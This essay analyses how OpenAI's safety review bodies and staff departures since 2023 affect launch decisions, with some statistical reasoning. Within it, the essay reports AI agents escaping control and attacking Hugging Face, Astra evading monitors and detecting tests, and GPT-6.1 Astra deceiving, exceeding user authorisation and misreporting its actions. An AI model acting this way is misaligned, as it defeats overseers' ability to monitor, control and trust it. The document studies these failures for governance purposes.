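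In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said its scaling policy had not required this restriction. The decision is therefore evidence that Anthropic's leaders were cautious in this case, but not that a reviewer could have imposed the restriction against their wishes.

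### OpenAI's staff group

OpenAI's SAG can only advise, but management would find some of its decisions awkward to ignore. Under the April 2025 framework, the group decides whether the policy covers a model in unclear cases, and whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. A High model needs adequate safeguards before launch, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A member who persuades the group that a model is Critical therefore triggers OpenAI's public commitment to those safeguards, even though the chief executive still makes the final decision.

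Other parts of the framework favour launching. The group tries to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible in routine cases but means that a member who wants a long delay has to justify it against that aim. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in one area of risk if it confirms that another developer has released an equally capable model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

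In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under this policy, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If it accepts the risk, it records why, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, and notes what could make that reasoning fail. Not For Private Gain calls the policy a watered-down version of the older framework, partly because it does not make the SAG responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. However, California can fine the company up to $1 million for each breach of the new policy. A dissenter at OpenAI can therefore appeal to the older policy, which gives the SAG a larger and clearer role, or to the new one, which the state can enforce.

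### How the board committee got its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, among its members. That September OpenAI made it an independent committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

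In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in return for about 20 concessions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can require safety measures, including halting a release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe all its meetings. When deciding safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.

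*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they also made those powers harder for OpenAI to take away. The company had granted them in 2024 and could presumably have withdrawn them before the agreements, but doing so now would mean breaking an agreement with two states. OpenAI's planned stock market flotation could test this protection, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive it.

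### Nine directors on both boards

Becht and colleagues warned that a bank's board may want the same risks as its chief executive. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to prevent this, but the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's weakens it. In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, so nine people were largely overseeing themselves. They have to set profits aside when they discuss safety and consider them again when they turn to other business.

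Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, has a platform that is a major OpenAI customer, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 also run companies that buy from OpenAI. A director whose business is waiting for a new model may be less willing to delay it. But customers also have reasons to want safe products, so these ties don't prove the directors are lenient.

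The committee also has no publicly known staff of its own. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and they work on grants and general operations. Taylor testified in court that the Foundation was a grantmaking organisation and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements require the company to provide the Foundation with people and resources free of charge, so the SSC may be able to borrow staff, but those staff would eventually return to the managers whose models they had been examining.

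In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He seems likely to object more readily than most members. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. In its announcement, the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job.

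Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano would join the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment therefore appears to meet a requirement in the agreements, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation.

If nobody has left, the committee now has five members, two of whom are not directors of the company. Christiano adds a vote, and his arrival may also make it easier for Kolter to object, since a single ally made people much more willing to contradict a majority in Asch's experiments. Christiano can also question a technical report without help, which is valuable on a part-time committee. But he and Kolter are a minority, and OpenAI has not published how many votes it takes to require a delay, so outsiders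 can't tell whether the two could stop a launch by themselves.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information or more data before a final review had also delayed models "many other times", and that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

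Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a company's description of its own policy, because he was under oath and gave a number. None of the other five companies has published a comparable figure. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. Knowing how long each delay lasted and whether the company had already promised customers a date would help, but neither is public.

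### A model that skipped review

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers thought a new model did not need that board's review. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's lawyer similarly claimed that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others it did not need one.

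David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, testified that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made a similar point about a release that had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model was a huge risk, but said the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

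In response, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, which Musk founded. Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. Neither does the comparison with xAI, since a company can be more careful than its competitor and still skip a review.

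If Murati's account is right, an executive only had to say that the launch didn't need a review to keep it from the board, however many dissenters the board had. Anyone checking a review body can look for launches that skipped review by comparing the list of launches with the list of reviews. OpenAI's current framework partly prevents this by having the SAG decide whether a doubtful case needs review, but leadership can still act without the group.

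### Whether warnings reached the committee before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was still training and testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no launch to block. The committee's job also covers model development, so the attack is a fair test of its oversight, though not of its willingness to block a launch.

Not For Private Gain describes several warning signs at OpenAI. In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but nobody understood how serious this was. In late June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the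 attack public.

It isn't publicly known whether the SSC heard about any of this beforehand. If it didn't, it lacked the information it needed to act, and another sceptical member might have made no difference. If it did and let the tests continue, it either judged the risk badly or was unwilling to object. It seems more likely that the SSC wasn't told, because the staff closest to the problem apparently didn't think it was serious, and people seldom brief directors on something they believe they have fixed. Natasha McCauley, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that the board at the time doubted it could trust what he told it. She was hardly neutral, but the SSC also depends on management for information.

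OpenAI has said that the SSC, Kolter's committee, is overseeing the investigation, so the committee is examining events that it may have failed to prevent. Two of the three safety researchers the company dismissed in October had worked on the investigation, so the committee may also have lost some of the people best able to inform it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet. It would be worth asking the SSC how many of those incidents it heard about, and how soon. Its directors would have had little reason to interrupt the tests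 after hearing of three incidents, but would have found it hard to explain letting them continue after hearing of dozens.

### How OpenAI cleared Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company came to this conclusion only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development until it had stronger safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

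OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It held back its largest training run until August 28, then restarted it under stricter security. On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

OpenAI assigned the burden of proof better than NASA's managers did before the 1986 Challenger launch, when engineers had to prove that the seals would fail. OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold, without requiring anyone to prove that the model was dangerous. Under that rule, a dissenter needs only a reasonable doubt to get more safeguards.

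The standard for clearing the model was less satisfactory. OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no specific safeguards for Critical models, because the company expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August it was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of following a standard set in advance. People who set a standard while a finished model awaits release may be tempted to pick one it can meet, and a sceptic has no earlier standard to hold them to.

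OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's reasons for releasing Astra. OpenAI had strengthened the protections against misuse, and its tests found Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its instructions. To its credit, the company also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to. But the overview doesn't mention the SSC, so readers can't tell whether the committee objected or asked for changes.

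The US government also examined Astra before its release and asked for no changes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), this review was voluntary and did not count as formal clearance. Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These outside testers had found worrying behaviour that OpenAI's public summary had not prepared readers to expect. The result doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra, because the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation.

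### The cancelled successor

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked for (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest public case of a blocked launch at any of the six companies, and it was probably expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thought the decision was right but that no private company should be making it. He also mentions the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to make its technology look powerful, and replies that investors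 had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Jackson attributes the decision to OpenAI without saying which body made it. If the SAG or the SSC forced the cancellation on managers who wanted to launch, it is strong evidence that OpenAI's reviewers can still block a launch. If managers cancelled the model themselves after seeing the test results, it is evidence of their caution but doesn't show whether the reviewers would have objected. Managers may also have cancelled it because they expected the reviewers to refuse, just as researchers fix their plans before a strict review board sees them. OpenAI intends to build later versions on the same underlying model, so the cancellation may turn out to be closer to a delay.

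### What two delays can show

Kolter's two formal delays mean little without the number of reviews, which is not public. Suppose there were 20 reviews, about one a month between the committee's reorganisation in September 2024 and his testimony in May 2026, and their outcomes were independent. A body that stops 10% of launches would have a 28.5% chance of recording exactly two delays, compared with 1.6% for a body that stops 1%, so two delays would be about 18 times as likely from the stricter body.

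That is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence. Someone who previously saw only a 20% chance that the SSC was the stricter kind of body should now put it at about 82%. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that there were 20 reviews.

| Number of reviews | Chance of exactly two delays if the body stops 10% of launches | Chance if it stops 1% | Which body fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
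| 20 | 28.5% | 1.6% | The stricter one, by 18 times |
| 50 | 7.8% | 7.6% | Neither |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18.5% | The more lenient one, by 114 times |

If the committee also reviews minor updates, it could easily have held 50 reviews or more, and the same testimony would not be evidence of strictness. The count of delays is also uncertain, because Kolter's "many other times" could include several informal delays on top of the two formal ones, which would make the committee look considerably stricter. Two formal delays in 20 reviews would already be a high rate compared with the Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study.

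A record with no delays is even easier to misread. If a body approved all 20 launches it reviewed, its true rate of stopping them could still be as high as 14%, because a body with that rate would have a 5% chance of approving 20 in a row. No refusal by Google DeepMind's or Meta's reviewers has become public, but that isn't enough evidence to conclude either that they never refuse or that they would refuse if they had to.

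Detecting a change after a dissenter leaves takes even more data. Even if the SSC's willingness to object never changed, there would be a 24% chance that both of its delays fell in the first ten of 20 reviews, which could make it look as though the committee had stopped objecting. A committee that used to stop 10% of launches would have to approve 29 in a row before there was less than a 5% chance of seeing such a run without any change. At one review a month, that would take more than two years, and several dangerous models could pass in the meantime.

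All these calculations treat launches as similar. But a body should stop more launches when the models are more dangerous, so a steady rate of delays could hide a decline in its standards. The Astra models of 2026 were more capable than the ones the committee reviewed in 2024. If the committee was still delaying launches at the same rate, we would need to know whether safeguards had improved as fast as the models to tell whether its standards had declined.

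OpenAI could make its record much more informative without revealing anything sensitive about its models. The agreements already require the company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to say in that report when and how the SSC used its powers. The most useful additions would be the number of reviews, the date and length of each delay, and whether the committee or management first proposed the delay.

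## What the departures at AI companies since 2023 do and do not show

Few of the people whose departures from AI companies have made the news since 2023 had a vote on launches. The table sorts the main departures by whether the company's reviewers lost a voting member, who helps make the decision; a staff reviewer, who assesses the launch and advises on it; or an informant, who supplies evidence. Some of the sorting is guesswork, because OpenAI doesn't publish the membership of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and most of its competitors publish even less.

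| Date | Who left | What the reviewers lost | Reason made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's board | Three voting members | Sam Altman's return as chief executive |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI | Informants | Leike: a dispute over priorities |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI | A member of the first safety committee, which could only advise | A job at Anthropic |
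| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Informant | Wish for more independence |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, OpenAI | Probably a staff reviewer | Wish for a change |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Informant | Nothing specific |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's head of safety | Probably a staff reviewer | Reorganisation |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Role in reviews not public | Fear that AI could cause human extinction |
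| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Informants | Disputed dismissals |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | Informant | The company's culture |

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Four of its six directors supported this: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and Altman returned within five days. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and he now sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

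OpenAI's directors did not trust Altman, the chief executive, but they were not voting on a launch or judging a particular model too dangerous to release. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The directors had found that Altman was not open with them about a range of issues, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models at the time. Sutskever had also told three other directors that he didn't think Altman should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

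We can learn more from this episode about power than about groupthink. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out once nearly all the staff took his side, and OpenAI's current directors know that. But delaying a model would provoke much less resistance than removing the chief executive, so the board might still be able to delay one.

Sutskever changed sides within three days and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. In Asch's experiments, losing an ally did the most damage when the ally joined the majority. But with so many employees behind Altman, the other three directors would probably have lost even if Sutskever had stayed with them.

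### The safety teams that broke up in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

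OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said his researchers had been struggling to get enough for crucial work. An article on the legal site Lawfare went further than the evidence when it concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI set up the first version of its safety committee in the same month, though with Altman on it, and a company can deny resources to a long-term research team while still testing its current products. The complaint about computing power is more useful than the general charge because it is specific and came from the person who ran the team.

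More people left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. It also reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for a loss that large. If each of the 30 had independently had a 15% chance of leaving within a year, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 26,000. If each had had a 30% chance, it would still be only 4%.

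But people don't leave independently. They follow colleagues they like working with, and the end of a team can unsettle everyone on it, so the calculation only shows that many of these departures probably had something in common, which need not have been a safety dispute. Schulman said he was going to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and technical work, not because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Six months later he moved to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, also went there after leaving OpenAI in November.

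Schulman and Weng had both belonged to the original safety committee, so their departures are the closest thing in 2024 to a loss of voting members. By the time Weng left, OpenAI had already replaced that committee with one of outside directors. The change removed staff experts but also Altman, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

Miles Brundage also left in October. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he had led a team working on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. OpenAI broke up that team too. Brundage wanted to write and speak more independently, and his case shows how a departure can reduce internal dissent while increasing public criticism. A launch committee loses an adviser, who can still criticize the company publicly but can no longer see unreleased models.

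### February and July 2026

Several people resigned from AI companies close together in February 2026, for reasons that varied much more than press coverage suggested. The coverage tended to treat the resignations as one wave. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, for example, reported that high-profile researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had quit and were raising concerns about safety, ethics and the rush to make money.

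Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, resigned on February 9, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he felt pressure to set aside what mattered most and that he planned to study poetry, so he probably didn't leave for a job at a rival. That same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Sharma may have known this was coming, but his letter is too vague to count as an objection to it.

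Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned that week over the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would eventually break its promises about how it would use the ads. Her objection to the launch was serious, but it concerned commercial influence and users' trust, which a body that reviews catastrophic risks would probably never have considered.

OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team that month and called this a routine reorganisation. The team had about seven members and worked on explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, so launch reviewers probably lost little evidence when it was disbanded. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and left in July.

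People also leave AI companies in large numbers from jobs that have nothing to do with safety. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February, and those six had mostly built models. Three people who worked on safety at xAI, including its head of product safety, had announced their departures around the start of the year without giving reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the three took part in launch decisions, because xAI doesn't name the "risk owners" in its safety framework.

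Google DeepMind is also hard to assess because it doesn't publish the full membership of its safety councils. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, but he had no known role in reviewing launches and said the company had acted responsibly.

The loss most likely to affect launch reviews directly came in July, when OpenAI's head of safety reportedly left during a reorganisation. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role. The disadvantage is that the person who has to deliver new models also supervises the people who test them. But the arrangement could help if it brings safety researchers into a project early enough to change it.

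This departure is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack later that month, because news of the departure broke on July 11, two weeks after staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests. By late September, OpenAI again had a head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who publicly explained why the company was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. One would not expect this from a company that had filled the post with somebody who never objects, though it doesn't show how much say Jain had in the decision.

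### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around October 1, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. They published their letter on October 8, and OpenAI defended itself the next day. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) relays the Journal's account that OpenAI dismissed them over an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

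OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies on handling information, but it has not given details. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

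The three researchers gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, so the two accounts conflict on why Korbak was dismissed. A written notice would have settled this.

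Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues explain in the letter that she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. He and his coauthors say that senior people at OpenAI knew about and supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

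They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that had made Astra harder to monitor. They argue that they had no reason to leak it, because the article damaged their own attempt to agree limits on such techniques with other companies. There were also rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, but they say the company never raised this with them.

Korbak and colleagues do not deny that information went to outsiders. They argue that they stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. If so, the dispute may be mostly about what was allowed, and both sides could be sincere. A company can reasonably dismiss people who share secrets without permission, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the details. But if OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct in September,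 employees would have good reason to suspect another motive for the dismissals.

Achiam took a position between the two. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had disclosed too little, because whether such a drastic step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved. This seems right. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had treated employees the same way if they shared similar information but had no record of raising safety concerns.

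Whatever the motive for the departures, the reviewers lost three people who produced evidence they needed. Korbak had investigated why the Astra models were harder to monitor. Wang had helped lead the programme that prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had tested whether models behave as intended. A member of the SAG who wanted to challenge a claim about monitoring would have had good reason to call one of them.

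It is harder to establish whether their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang warned employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Forlini reported continuing debate within OpenAI about the dismissals, so staff had evidently not stopped talking. But complaining to a friend about a dismissal is much easier than objecting to a launch in front of the person who ordered it. Not knowing exactly what the three were dismissed for probably makes any fear worse, since staff may avoid all contact with outsiders to be safe.

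### Robinson's essay

David Robinson's resignation became public the same week, with an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch covered the essay and reported no connection with the dismissals.

Robinson was well placed to judge OpenAI's reviews. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). So while OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy, it lost someone who knew what that policy was supposed to mean.

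He argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

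Robinson's account resembles Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster, in which capable people followed their usual procedures and gradually accepted more risk. If Robinson is right, groupthink is not the main problem, and adding one outspoken member to a committee wouldn't help much, because the new member would face the same launch schedule and the same expectation that the company could fix problems later.

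OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The reply is somewhat credible because OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only five days before the essay appeared.

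The cancellation is also compatible with Robinson's criticism, because a company can be willing to stop a launch at the last moment and still be moving too fast to catch every problem. OpenAI had built the model and planned to launch it in October before tests showed that it wasn't fit for release. In September alone, it had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

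Some online commenters dismissed Robinson's essay, suggesting that people in AI develop moral objections once they have made enough money. They wanted anyone who resigns on principle to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Financial security may well explain why someone can afford to leave and speak out, but it has little bearing on whether their criticism is correct.

### Employees who still speak in public

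Anthropic employees criticised the industry under their own names within hours of a colleague's resignation, which suggests that departures have not frightened everyone who stayed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on September 9 that he was leaving because AI could cause human extinction, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought that public criticism from current employees distinguished the case from earlier resignations.

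The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had shown similar openness on a larger scale in July. It warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace. It collected 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. By Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 of the signers, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

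But signing took little courage at OpenAI. The petition did not ask any company to stop or criticise a particular launch, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed it, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Signing took more independence at Meta, where the chief scientist signed even though the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the petition on the day OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

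Hubinger's reply to Coxon has the same limitation as evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the idea, so an employee who warns about AI in general may be agreeing with management. Sherf and colleagues' results suggest that someone could warn publicly about extinction and still not raise concerns about a model due to launch next month.

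The petition also came two months before the October dismissals. It shows that hundreds of OpenAI employees were willing to sign a public warning in July, but not whether they would sign one now. According to the researchers' letter, Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition then popularised. Colleagues who signed might therefore reasonably take her dismissal as a warning, even if it was unrelated to the petition.

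OpenAI's recent decisions are stronger evidence against a simple decline. In September the Foundation put Paul Christiano, a known sceptic, on the Safety and Security Committee, and Zico Kolter testified that the committee had formally delayed two releases. OpenAI also slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), by early October the company had stopped training its most advanced models and had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

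The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also rested on a fairly clear standard, that a new model should be no worse than the last. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. A lone sceptic can hold colleagues to this rule, but a series of models that each just match their predecessor would keep any fault the first one had.

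None of this rules out harm from the departures. A company can become more cautious after a public scandal while losing the people who would have warned it about the next one. The attack on Hugging Face put OpenAI under pressure from regulators, customers and its own staff, and for several months that pressure could easily have outweighed the loss of a few researchers.

### Ordinary turnover, job offers and reorganisation

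News reports give a misleading picture of how many people leave, because they cover those who leave publicly or had important jobs. If the leading AI companies together employed 500 people on safety and 15% left each year, about 75 would leave in an ordinary year, several times as many as the dozen or so whose exits attracted attention in 2026. We therefore can't tell from the number of news stories whether safety staff are leaving faster than usual.

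Offers from rivals are a good explanation for some departures. Schulman and Weng both went on to senior roles at other AI companies, which suggests that they didn't object to building advanced AI. OpenAI lost two experienced people, but the industry kept them. A reviewer who moves from a careless company to a careful one could still make the industry less safe, because the careless company needs objections most and may have nobody left to raise them.

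Reorganisation is a plausible explanation for the July departure and the end of the mission alignment team. It is a weaker one for the departures of Leike, who described a long dispute with the leadership, and Robinson, who published his reasons. Managers can also use a reorganisation to remove a critic without a dismissal, and from outside this looks the same as combining two teams to save money. None of the companies has published enough for outsiders to tell who still sees the evidence before a launch.

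The October dismissals are the hardest to attribute to ordinary turnover, because OpenAI dismissed three people at once, all of whom worked on related subjects. But the dismissals could have had a common cause unrelated to the employees' views. Two of the three regularly dealt with outside organisations about sensitive matters, so they had more opportunities than most employees to break a confidentiality rule.

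### The six groupthink predictions

Janis's theory is about what happens among the members of a group, but since November 2023 the AI companies have mostly lost people who gave information to a group without being members of it. The record of departures is therefore a weak test of the six predictions drawn from groupthink research, and it does not clearly support any of them.

1. *A chair who pushes a preferred outcome will narrow the discussion.* Unknown. Neither the SAG nor the SSC publishes minutes. Kolter's testimony that the SSC met no pushback concerned its dealings with management and did not cover how he runs its meetings.
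2. *A body without a methodical procedure will agree too early.* Unknown. OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra without a standard set in advance for the safeguards such a model needed, which is a gap in procedure. But its reviewers might have argued until the last day.
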